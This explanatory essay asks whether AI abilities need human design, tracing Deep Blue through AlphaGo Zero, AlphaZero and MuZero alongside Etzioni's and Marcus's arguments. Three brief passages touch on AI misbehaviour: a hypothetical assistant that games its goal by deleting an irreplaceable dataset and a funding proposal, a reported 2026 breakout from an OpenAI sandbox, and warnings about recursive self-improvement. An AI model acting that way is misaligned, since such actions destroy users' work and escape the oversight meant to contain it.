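# Do AI advances still need extensive manual design, or can they be learned from a specification alone?

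## What does it mean to say that AI advances need manual design?

Manual design is the work people do to give an artificial intelligence (AI) system an ability. They write down facts and strategies, build the procedure by which the system learns, and decide what counts as success. Many people think that every AI advance so far came from this work and that AI will not advance without it. Others think a system can acquire an ability from a specification alone. A specification states what counts as success, as the rules of a game do, but not how to achieve it. Much of the argument has been about the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind trained partly on human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules, used no human games, and became even stronger.

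Two months after AlphaGo's victory, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, expressed the first view: "Machine learning is still 99% human work." Vanian (2016) reported the remark in *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Still A Work In Progress*. Etzioni was arguing at a San Francisco conference that AlphaGo's success would be hard to repeat in other situations. Vanian gives no unit for the percentage (hours, money, lines of code), so it is better to read it as a slogan than as a measurement. An older program, in which people wrote most of the skill themselves, is the easiest way to see what it could mean.

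### Deep Blue and hand-built skill

Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It chose its moves by tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one. No search can follow most chess positions to the end of the game, so the program has to stop somewhere and put a number on the position it has reached. The formula for that number is the evaluation function. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

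score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature of the position, such as an extra pawn or an exposed king, and each w sets how much that feature counts. To choose its next move, the program works backward from distant positions, on the assumption that both players will pick the moves that score best for them.

Deep Blue had roughly 8,000 such features and at its peak evaluated about 200 million positions a second, according to the physicist Michael Nielsen, who draws on a paper by three of its builders. Many of the features encoded expert chess knowledge. For example, a rook is worth more on an open file, a column of the board where no pawn blocks it. The builders refined this rule by giving the rook about half the value of an open file when the blocking pawn was in a position to capture an enemy pawn. That refinement was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Other features came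 from expert analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost. None of this work was useful for a different game. Gradient Flow's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* points out that Deep Blue had encyclopedic knowledge of chess openings but could not play Go even at a basic level.

People disagree about whether Deep Blue is an example of human knowledge winning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, credits its massive search. He uses it in his essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, which is that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computing end up beating methods built on experts' understanding. Nielsen thinks Deep Blue won through search and expert knowledge together. He also guesses, admitting that he has no evidence, that the self-taught approach of DeepMind's later programs would have lost badly to Deep Blue if anyone had tried it in 1997. If he is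 right, whether an advance needs manual design depends on when it is attempted, since people may have to supply chess knowledge while computing is expensive but be able to leave it out twenty years later.

### Skill that a machine learns

Machine learning replaces the handwritten formula with one that a computer fits to data. The usual formula today is a neural network, a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a picture, say, or the contents of each point on a Go board), passes them through layers of simple units, and puts out another list. A single unit computes

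output = g(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are its inputs, the w's and b are weights, and g is a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. This looks a lot like Deep Blue's evaluation function. The difference is that nobody chooses the weights, and nobody names the features that the inner layers come to compute.

Training is the process that sets the weights. In its most familiar form people supply examples with the right answers attached. Etzioni (2017), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a public lecture, used pictures of cats, dogs and flying animals: people choose the categories, people collect the examples as lists of numbers, and people label each one. The network then guesses a label. A loss function turns its errors into a single number L, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L:

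new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size, and ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. After many repetitions, the network usually gives good answers for new pictures too.

Reinforcement learning doesn't use labels. It trains a system by trial and error, making actions that lead to reward more likely. In Go, the reward might be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. No one marks individual moves as good or bad, so the network has to learn which ones were good from the statistics of many games. In self-play, the system produces its own training experience by playing against copies of itself. Its opponent is then always about as strong as it is, and only computing time limits the number of games.

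A game's specification is short and exact because the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. Most goals are harder to write down. In the same lecture, Etzioni imagines telling a digital assistant to reduce his hard drive usage. The assistant deletes a dataset that took years to assemble, then a funding proposal and every copy of it. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal specification while missing its purpose.

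### What Etzioni says people supply

In 2016 Etzioni listed two things people had done for AlphaGo, which were building its neural networks and deciding which data to feed it. Vanian reported that Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said at the same conference that Baidu sometimes launched products specifically to gather data, which helps Etzioni's case. By the 2017 lecture the list also included the categories, the examples and the labels, so that on this account the algorithm does only "the last mile of learning."

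Etzioni repeated the 99 percent figure in March 2018, and MIT Technology Review reported his reasons. He said that machine learning needs large amounts of data, that people have to label all of it, and that they then have to supply suitable algorithms. His claim about labels was already wrong in general, because AlphaGo Zero, which had appeared five months earlier, used no human-labeled data, but his claim about algorithms was still true.

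His fullest version came in February 2020, in an article for the same magazine. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if…"*, by a critic on the forum LessWrong, reproduces it with objections. Etzioni now answered the example of the self-taught programs by arguing that most of the supposed intelligence in game-playing systems is human work to frame the problem and design the solution. AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi, had learned Go in hours but had hardly broadened its scope since 2017. He granted that methods such as deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) are general, but wrote that applying them to a particular task "requires extensive human intervention." He compared machines that learn to baby penguins that "fish" by swallowing what their parents have caught and chewed. This is a better argument than the one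 about labels because it predicts that each new task should take years of fresh human work.

In the article, Etzioni also named four developments that would show that human-level AI is near. He called them canaries, after the birds whose collapse warned coal miners of gas. The first is the automatic formulation of learning problems. The others are self-driving cars that match human drivers, AI doctors that can interview patients and weigh complications, and limited versions of the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation), such as a voice assistant holding a substantive dialogue on a rich topic.

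His first canary was a machine that sets itself problems to learn from, as a teenager does without much thought. She wants to be independent of her parents, so she decides to learn to drive. She picks parallel parking to work on, notices that the angle was wrong this time, and remembers what the instructor said about the mirrors. He wrote in 2020 that no machine came close to doing this. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), the transcript of a conversation that October, he described the missing program as one that would pick something to learn, label the data and formulate the loss function. In the same conversation he called AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol "a human victory."

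The LessWrong critic accepted the first canary and the point about games, but not the point about penguins. The *Response* objected that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, got very little spoon-feeding, because its makers trained it on a huge amount of internet text. This is a strong objection to the claim that people must label everything, but a weaker one to the claim that AI needs human input, because people had written nearly all of that text.

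Etzioni's more recent remarks are about other topics. At a 2026 event, he called AI agents (language models that act over many steps) "power tools, but still tools," and complained that an agent may save ninety minutes on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. In GeekWire's report of the event, he neither repeats the 99 percent figure nor retracts it. That October, Etzioni (2026) described in *Etzioni on AI* a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark in which they disagreed about whether a breakout from an OpenAI sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) that summer was a case of rogue AI or of human error.

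### Three kinds of human work

Etzioni's lists contain three kinds of items, and one kind could still need manual design even if another did not. Task knowledge is facts or strategy about one task that people put into a system, either by code, like Deep Blue's rule about rooks, or by example, like a picture labeled "cat". The neural networks and algorithms belong to the learning method, which is the network, training procedure and search that turn experience into skill. The categories, the loss function, the rules of Go and the decision to work on Go are specification.

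Some manual design changes the learning method and adds task knowledge at the same time. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist whom Nielsen quotes, pointed to problems in lattice field theory (particle physics computed on a grid of points) that were nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but became workable once people built the symmetries of the physics into the network. This is also decent evidence that human knowledge was still useful in some fields long after chess programs could do without it.

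With the three kinds apart, the claim that AI advances need manual design comes in three strengths.

| Version | What people must supply | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Task knowledge, the learning method and the specification | A system that reaches the highest level at a hard task with no human examples and no built-in strategy |
| Middle | The learning method and the specification | An automatic process that finds a learning method better than the best human one, and better on tasks it was not tuned for |
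| Weak | The specification | A system that picks its own problem, writes its own measure of success, and produces something people turn out to value |

The stronger versions of the claim imply the weaker ones, but not the reverse, so a program that learns a game without human examples can refute the strong version without affecting the other two. Etzioni's first canary is mainly relevant to the weak version, because choosing what to learn and writing the loss function are both part of specifying the problem.

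A single clear counterexample refutes the claim that every advance needs task knowledge, but not the claim that most do, since someone who holds that view can fairly answer that Go is unusual. If any human contribution upstream counts as manual design, no evidence could refute either claim, because people built the computers and founded the companies. Etzioni's remark about the years it takes to carry success from one task to the next avoids this problem because it concerns whether people have to do the work again for each advance. If people build a learning method once and it then masters fifty tasks, they did most of the work for the first task and very little for the other forty-nine.

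### Needing design and needing human designers

Even if the middle version is true in the sense that every better AI system will take a great deal of careful engineering, people may not have to do that engineering. Astronomical tables once required rooms full of human clerks doing arithmetic. The tables still require the arithmetic, but computers now do it. AI advances up to Etzioni's 2016 remark required design, and people did the designing, as we would expect in a period when nothing else could do it.

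Researchers can test whether an ability needs design by removing the design and seeing whether the ability still appears. Removing the human games from AlphaGo's training was one such experiment. To test whether the ability needs human designers, they can instead give the design work to an AI system and compare the result with what good engineers produce.

Only the second claim bears on whether AI research can be automated. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported a warning from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and from scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. The usual mechanism in such warnings is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. This process requires AI systems to become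 good at design, but design can remain necessary.

Etzioni could reply with the distinction he drew in 2017 between intelligence and autonomy. He said AlphaGo could choose only its next move, and could not even decide to play another game. Likewise, an AI system might do excellent engineering and still need a person to tell it what to build. But the speed of progress depends more on how much human work is left than on whether any is left. If a person spends an afternoon choosing a goal and the system then does a year's worth of engineering, the person has added little delay.

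## How can a program master Go from the rules alone?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. They capture enemy stones by surrounding them and compete to control more of the board. The rules are short, but the methods behind Deep Blue worked badly for Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) attributes this to the enormous number of possible continuations and the difficulty of judging a position. Early in a game a player has more than 300 legal moves, against 30 or 40 in a typical chess position, so a program that tries every move can search only a few moves ahead. No one found a list of features that a program could use to judge reliably who was ahead. A program that starts from the rules therefore has to learn which moves are worth considering and who is likely to win.

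### Backgammon, and Go with human help

In the early 1990s, Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, learned to judge positions by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a small neural network that estimated the result of a game from a given position. To choose a move, the program scored every position it could reach with its dice roll and picked the best. It did this for both sides from the first game, when its weights were random and a game could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60.

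The training rule compares each estimate with the next one:

change in w = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Here Yₜ is the estimate at move t, α is a small step size, and ∇Yₖ is how the estimate at an earlier move k changes with each weight. If the estimate drops from 0.6 to 0.4 in one move, the rule lowers the estimates for the positions that led there. The number λ, between 0 and 1, weakens the correction for positions further back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁. Over many games, information about who won spreads backward from the last moves to the first.

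A version of TD-Gammon given only the positions of the backgammon checkers reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games of self-play. It was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games using handmade features. But the versions of TD-Gammon that played champions also used those features. The best of them lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. TD-Gammon is therefore good evidence that self-play can replace human games, but weaker evidence that a program can reach the top level without any task knowledge.

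Tesauro also doubted that the result would carry over easily to chess or Go. He thought the dice had helped a lot because they pushed the program into varied positions, kept games from looping, and made the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. Without dice, he warned, a program playing itself might explore a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work in those games. He suggested adding artificial randomness, which AlphaGo Zero later used.

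For AlphaGo, DeepMind trained a policy network to predict people's moves in about 30 million positions from an online Go server, then improved it by reinforcement learning. A separate value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. During a match, a tree search used the policy network to pick promising moves. It judged the resulting positions with the value network and with rollouts, which are fast games played to the end by a simpler program. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a larger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 the following March. Because AlphaGo's self-play started from a network trained to imitate people, these matches could not show how much the human games mattered.

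### One network with two outputs

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, reported what happened when they left the human games out. AlphaGo Zero has a single network in place of AlphaGo's two, and it does without rollouts:

(p, v) = f(s), with weights θ

The input s is the current board, the seven positions before it, and whose turn it is. The network needs the earlier positions because the rules forbid some repetitions. The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player about to move. A v of 0.9 means a nearly certain win. Both outputs are useless before training because the weights are random.

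### How the search improves on the network's first guess

A player that simply chose the move with the highest p would be acting on a first impression. AlphaGo Zero instead spends 1,600 simulations on each move during training. A simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest score (defined below), then the highest-scoring reply, and so on, until the line reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated.
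2. Run the network once on that position and store its p and v.
3. Go back up the line. Add one to the visit count of every move on it, and average the new v into that move's value, with the sign flipped where it is the opponent's turn.

This procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search, after the random games that older versions used to judge positions. The score that steers it is

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

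Q is the average value the search has found for the move, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has visited it. The total is the number of visits to all moves available in that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The second part of the formula gives a bonus to moves with a high P that the search has rarely visited.

Suppose a position has three possible moves, c is 1, and the search has made nine visits so far. The square root of nine is 3, which gives:

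| Move | Visits N | Probability P | Value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 3/7 ≈ 0.21 | 0.31 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4 × 3/3 = 0.40 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.15 | −0.05 |

The search tries B next, although A has the higher value, because B's average is unreliable after only two visits. If the new simulation returns a poor result of −0.25, B's average over three visits falls to −0.05 and its score to about 0.27, while A's score rises slightly to 0.33, so the search goes back to A. If the simulation returns +0.35 instead, B keeps the lead. As visits increase, the bonus shrinks and the values the search has found count for more.

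After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into new probabilities, π. In its simplest form, π is each move's share of the visits. After the nine visits in the table, it is 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11, compared with the network's initial estimates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The search has shifted probability toward A because it evaluated positions that could follow each move. A setting called temperature can shift π further toward the most visited move, until the program always plays it.

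Search makes the program very much stronger. Silver and colleagues measured the improvement on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The final AlphaGo Zero network had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move it ranked highest without searching, and 5,185 with search.

### The training loop

The search gives the network something better than itself to imitate. AlphaGo Zero plays a complete game against itself, with a fresh search before every move, and stores each position together with its π. At the end the rules determine the winner, and the program labels every stored position with z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if not. Training then adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

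loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave a position a v of 0.1 and the player won, the term is 0.9², or 0.81, and it shrinks as v rises toward 1. The second term is smallest when p equals π. For the three moves above, it is about 0.92, and it would fall to 0.85 if the network learned to give the search's probabilities directly. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorize particular games. Its constant c is unrelated to the one in the search.

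The new network then guides the next round of searches. Because its initial estimates are better, the same 1,600 simulations explore good lines more deeply and yield a better π, which becomes the next target. The program played 25,000 games in each round. It switched to a new version of the network for generating games only if that version won more than 55 percent of 400 games against the best one so far.

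Besides its own judgments, the program learns from facts that the rules supply in two ways. The rules determine who won each game, and they also govern the search, so every line it examines is a possible continuation and every finished game in it has a true score. Even when both sides play at random, someone wins, and positions near the end of the game are closely tied to the result, so the network can learn to judge those first. Once it can tell that a late position is won, a search that starts a few moves earlier can find moves that lead there, and the network can then learn to judge the earlier positions.

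Nothing in the loop guarantees that the program will keep improving. Earlier research had suggested that self-play would cycle through the same strategies or forget what it had learned, but Silver and colleagues saw neither problem. To provide the variety that Tesauro got from dice, they mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter. For the first 30 moves of each game, they also chose moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always taking the most visited. This randomness does not lead the program into every kind of position, and opponents later found weaknesses in programs trained this way.

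### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, even though that version had taken months to train. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the same time limits as Lee's match in Seoul. It played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks, while the older program used 48.

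The three-day training time understates how much computation was needed. The search for each move took about 0.4 seconds, so if a game lasts around 200 moves, 4.9 million games would take more than twelve years with searches run one at a time. Finishing in three days requires running about 1,500 searches at once.

In a second run, a network twice as deep trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but had started from human games and used handmade features.

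The 100–0 score does not isolate the effect of removing human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a much better network design. Silver and colleagues ran a more direct comparison, training a network of the same design to imitate moves from a large collection of human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did (54 percent against 49), but the self-taught player beat it within a day of training. The human games came from amateurs, which limits this comparison, and Master differed from AlphaGo Zero in more than its human data. Both results still favor the self-taught player, and AlphaGo Zero is enough to refute the strong version of the claim about manual design, that people must also supply task knowledge, although people still supplied the network design, the search and the training procedure.

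After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours its play reflected the basics of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive, and by 70 hours it was fighting several complicated battles in one game. Along the way it rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later it chose previously unknown variations over them. Human beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

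In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described the program as free from "the limits of human knowledge". This is a fair description for Go. They also hoped similar techniques would work for other structured problems, such as protein folding, but success in one game could not establish that.

### From Go to chess and shogi

Go suits this kind of network unusually well. Its rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on which points are next to each other. AlphaGo Zero's network was modeled on image-recognition networks, which are good at finding such local patterns. Chess is a poorer fit because pawns move only forward, castling differs between the two sides of the board, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Still, two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same method to chess and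 shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, producing AlphaZero.

They changed rather little:

- AlphaZero estimates the expected result, with a draw counting as 0, because chess and shogi games can end in draws.
- AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its meaning, and so got eight training positions from each one. AlphaZero gives this up, since it is false for chess.
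- AlphaZero updates one network continuously and drops the 400-game matches between old and new versions.
- All three games share the same settings, apart from the amount of exploration noise and, in the later version of the work, the schedule for the size of training steps.

Each game still had its own network, which trained from random weights and could play only that game. People also had to encode each game's pieces and moves for the network. For chess, they encoded the moves as a grid of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program removed the illegal ones.

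AlphaZero's opponents were the strongest specialized programs of the time, Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion. Like Deep Blue, both used handmade features and a fast search with many expert-designed refinements. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after about two. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, but compensated by concentrating on far fewer lines of play. During training, it also discovered the twelve most popular human openings by itself and played each of them often at some stage.

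The AlphaZero training program worked for both chess and shogi with almost no changes. The new human work for each game was mainly writing the rules in a form the network could use. This is relevant to Etzioni's argument that each new task takes years of fresh human work.

### Was the match against Stockfish fair?

AlphaZero won 28 games of the first 100-game match against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Each program had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish ran 64 threads (parallel streams of computation) but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analyzed.

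Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, called the result "not particularly meaningful," and Doggers printed his objections in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. He argued that a fixed minute per move wasted the extensive work Stockfish's developers had put into having it identify critical moments and spend extra time on them. The version was also a year old, had not been properly tested with so many threads, and had far too little memory for them. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) added that most chess competitions, for people or programs, give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also considered the "four hours" of learning highly misleading, with some justification, since 5,000 TPUs were generating games during training and four hours therefore amounts to more than two years on a single chip.

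AlphaZero used thousands of chips for training, but in its match against Stockfish it ran on one machine with four TPUs. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura confused training with playing when he complained that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had something like a laptop. Romstad was right, though, that ordinary users could not buy the hardware AlphaZero played on.

A year later, in December 2018, DeepMind published a rematch against Stockfish. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported 1,000 games with three hours per player and 15 extra seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship.

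| Opponent | 2017 match (100 games) | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% of games won |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day version (Go) | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% of games won |

As Romstad had predicted, the share of draws rose, from 72 to 84 percent. With a draw counted as half a win, AlphaZero's score fell from 64 percent to about 57, but it still won 155 of the 161 games that had a winner. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves. The chess news site chess24, which had covered the criticism, judged the new matches much more rigorous.

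No one can make the hardware exactly equal, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero's network runs slowly without them. But AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which is the best evidence that hardware did not decide the result. The exact margin matters little to the question of manual design, because Stockfish was built on decades of human work on chess, and even drawing the match would have been remarkable for a program with none of that knowledge.

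Researchers outside DeepMind have also reproduced the method. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes an open-source version of AlphaZero for Go that reached superhuman strength after training on 2,000 graphics processors. So the method works without unpublished tricks from DeepMind, though it requires computing power that *ELF OpenGo* calls unattainable for most of the research community.

### MuZero and the rules of the game

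AlphaZero's search needs the rules at every step. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) list three uses for them: determining which position follows a move, which moves are legal, and when the game is over. Their program, MuZero, replaces all three with learned predictions. This matters because few problems outside board games come with exact rules that a program can use to look ahead.

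MuZero has three connected networks:

- **Representation:** s₀ = h(observations). This turns what the program has seen, such as recent boards or video-game screens, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- **Dynamics:** (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ). Given a hidden state and a move a, this predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state.
- **Prediction:** (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ). This gives move probabilities and an expected result, like AlphaZero's network.

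The search works much as before, except that it moves from one hidden state to the next with g instead of from one board to the next with the rules. Training takes a stretch of a game that MuZero has played, feeds in the moves actually made, and runs the networks five steps ahead. At each step it compares the predictions with what the program recorded:

loss = Σₖ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + c‖θ‖²

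This loss only requires the hidden state to be useful for predicting rewards, results and good moves. The state doesn't have to look like a Go board, or even contain enough information to reconstruct one. MuZero also doesn't receive a list of legal moves inside the search, but it soon gives illegal moves almost no probability because they never occur in the games it trains on.

MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero at Go with smaller networks, and matched it at chess and shogi. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested whether its learned model of Go stayed accurate when the program looked further ahead than in training. They gave MuZero up to ten seconds per move instead of a tenth of a second, and it improved as much as AlphaZero did with the real rules. For each board game, they used 1,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 to train the networks.

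MuZero still relies on the rules of the game. A separate program runs the real game, lists the legal moves in the current position and determines the winner, so MuZero gets the specification by acting and observing the results. The method can't learn without a program to play against that provides true results.

The same algorithm also learned 57 video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, from the screen images and the score. The standard measure sets random play at 0 percent and a human tester at 100 percent. MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041 percent, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of them. In February 2020, Etzioni complained that AlphaZero had hardly broadened its scope since 2017. That complaint was already out of date because the MuZero paper had come out three months earlier, although the paper still covered only games.

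Despite its high median score, MuZero failed completely at some games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must pass a long series of ladders, ropes and enemies before scoring anything, the human tester averaged 4,753 points and MuZero 0. A program that learns from a score has to earn some points by accident before it can learn how to earn more. MuZero also needed far more practice than a person does. Its main results took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A variant that searched its old games again with newer networks needed only 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, but its median score was lower, at 731 percent.

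## What did the engineers of these systems still design by hand?

The builders of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero published lists of what they had told the programs about the games. Silver and colleagues described the AlphaGo Zero list as the knowledge that someone would have to replace before the program could learn another two-player game. It has four items:

1. AlphaGo Zero gets the legal moves in every position and an exact simulator of what each move does to the board. Games end when both players pass, or after 722 moves.
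2. It gets a scoring method, called Tromp-Taylor scoring, that works for any final position. The methods people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territories.
3. Its network receives the position as a 19 × 19 image, so the structure of the network matches the grid of the board.
4. Its training and search exploit the symmetries of Go. Besides rotations and reflections, these include swapping the colors, apart from the points that compensate White for moving second.

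AlphaGo Zero had to learn everything else about Go. For example, all earlier programs had a rule against filling in one's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule and had to learn that filling them in loses games.

For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues dropped the symmetries and adapted the other items to three games. They also set a maximum game length and scaled the exploration noise according to the typical number of legal moves. The noise parameter is 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, and lower values concentrate the noise on a smaller share of the moves.

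Most of the new work for each game was encoding positions for the network. A Go position takes 17 grids of numbers. Chess takes 119, because each type of piece needs its own grid and the input must also include castling rights and repeated positions. Shogi takes 362, partly because captured pieces can return to the board. But Silver and colleagues found that training worked with many reasonable encodings. When they replaced the grids of possible moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost the same.

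### Designing the learning method

These lists leave out most of the learning method because it contains no facts about a particular game. AlphaGo Zero's training settings, like its network, came from image recognition. An automatic tuning program chose the search settings by testing how well AlphaGo Zero played with them, and DeepMind ran the program again before the 40-day training run. So software was already doing a small part of the design in 2017. Once training began, it continued without human intervention.

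The choice of network made a large difference to how well the program played. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero's design with that of the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, training every network on the same two million games of self-play. The newer design is a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. This change raised the program's rating by more than 600 Elo points. Using one network to choose moves and predict results, instead of two, added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97 games in 100. People had to devise both changes, although neither adds any Go strategy to the program.

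Schrittwieser and colleagues took most of MuZero's design from AlphaZero, including its network structure and search settings, and adjusted it by hand. In chess, they showed the network the last 100 positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws correctly. For Atari games, they cut the search from 800 simulations to 50 and borrowed the discount, a factor that makes later rewards count for slightly less, from an earlier Atari program. The search formula needs values on a fixed scale, but Atari scores have no common maximum. They had the program rescale values by the lowest and highest it had found so far in that search, to avoid building in knowledge of each game's maximum.

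Deep Blue's engineers, by contrast, wanted as much chess knowledge as possible on the chip, with speed second, according to Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the team. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) wrote that they even had to add knowledge that no chess book contained, to correct strange behavior in the machine that human players never show. AlphaGo falls in between, since it first learned from human games, which Quanta Magazine (2017) counted at 100,000.

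| Program | Task knowledge | Learning method | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | About 8,000 evaluation features; opening moves from grandmaster games | Almost no learning; a hand-designed search on custom chips | Rules of chess |
| AlphaGo | 100,000 human games; handmade Go features | Two networks, imitation followed by self-play, tree search with rollouts | Rules of Go, used as a simulator |
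| AlphaGo Zero | Board symmetries; grid-shaped input | One residual network, self-play, tree search, automatically tuned search settings | Rules of Go, used as a simulator; scoring method; move limit |
| AlphaZero | Encodings of boards and moves; typical number of legal moves | Nearly the same as AlphaGo Zero, with shared settings for three games | Rules of each game, used as a simulator; move limit |
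| MuZero | Encodings of boards and screens; a few settings for each type of game | AlphaZero's search plus a learned model of the game | A separate program that runs the game and reports legal moves and rewards |

From Deep Blue to MuZero, the task knowledge shrinks to almost nothing, but the learning method becomes more elaborate. The columns overlap a little. For example, a simulator specifies success, but it also gives the search perfect predictions of what each move will do. MuZero's results show that the search can work without the simulator's predictions.

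### Was AlphaGo Zero a blank slate?

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero's learning as *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate, and Silver and Hassabis wrote of a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input". Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought this was badly overstated. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, expressed the ability of a person or machine as a function of four things:

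cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing the world, k for built-in knowledge, and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be tiny, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

AlphaGo Zero still depended on manual design. Its programmers built in tree search and convolution, a network structure that applies the same small pattern detector at every point on the board. They also supplied the rules, the board and the symmetries. The team knew a great deal about Go, too. The European champion Fan Hui was one of the AlphaGo Zero paper's seventeen authors, and ten of the seventeen had worked on the original AlphaGo paper. Gary Marcus concluded that the program showed the power of "building in the right stuff to begin with."

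Marcus compared it with DeepMind's 2015 system for playing Atari games, which had no rules, no tree search, no representation of particular games beyond the screen, the score and the joystick, and no tricks for multiplying its training data. He guessed that DeepMind had tried that system on Go and not reported the failure. He had no evidence for this, but a later experiment gives his wider point some support. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training with Q-learning, the type of trial-and-error method that the Atari system used. On the game *Ms. Pac-Man*, with the same network size and amount of training, the altered program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. If search helps that much in an arcade game, it probably matters even more in Go.

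Marcus is therefore right that these programs depended on human design. But the strong version of the claim about manual design concerns task knowledge, and most of the items he lists aren't task knowledge. Tree search contains no information about which Go moves are good, and the same search works for shogi. Fan Hui's expertise may have helped DeepMind develop the method, but it can't explain why that method also beat the best shogi program.

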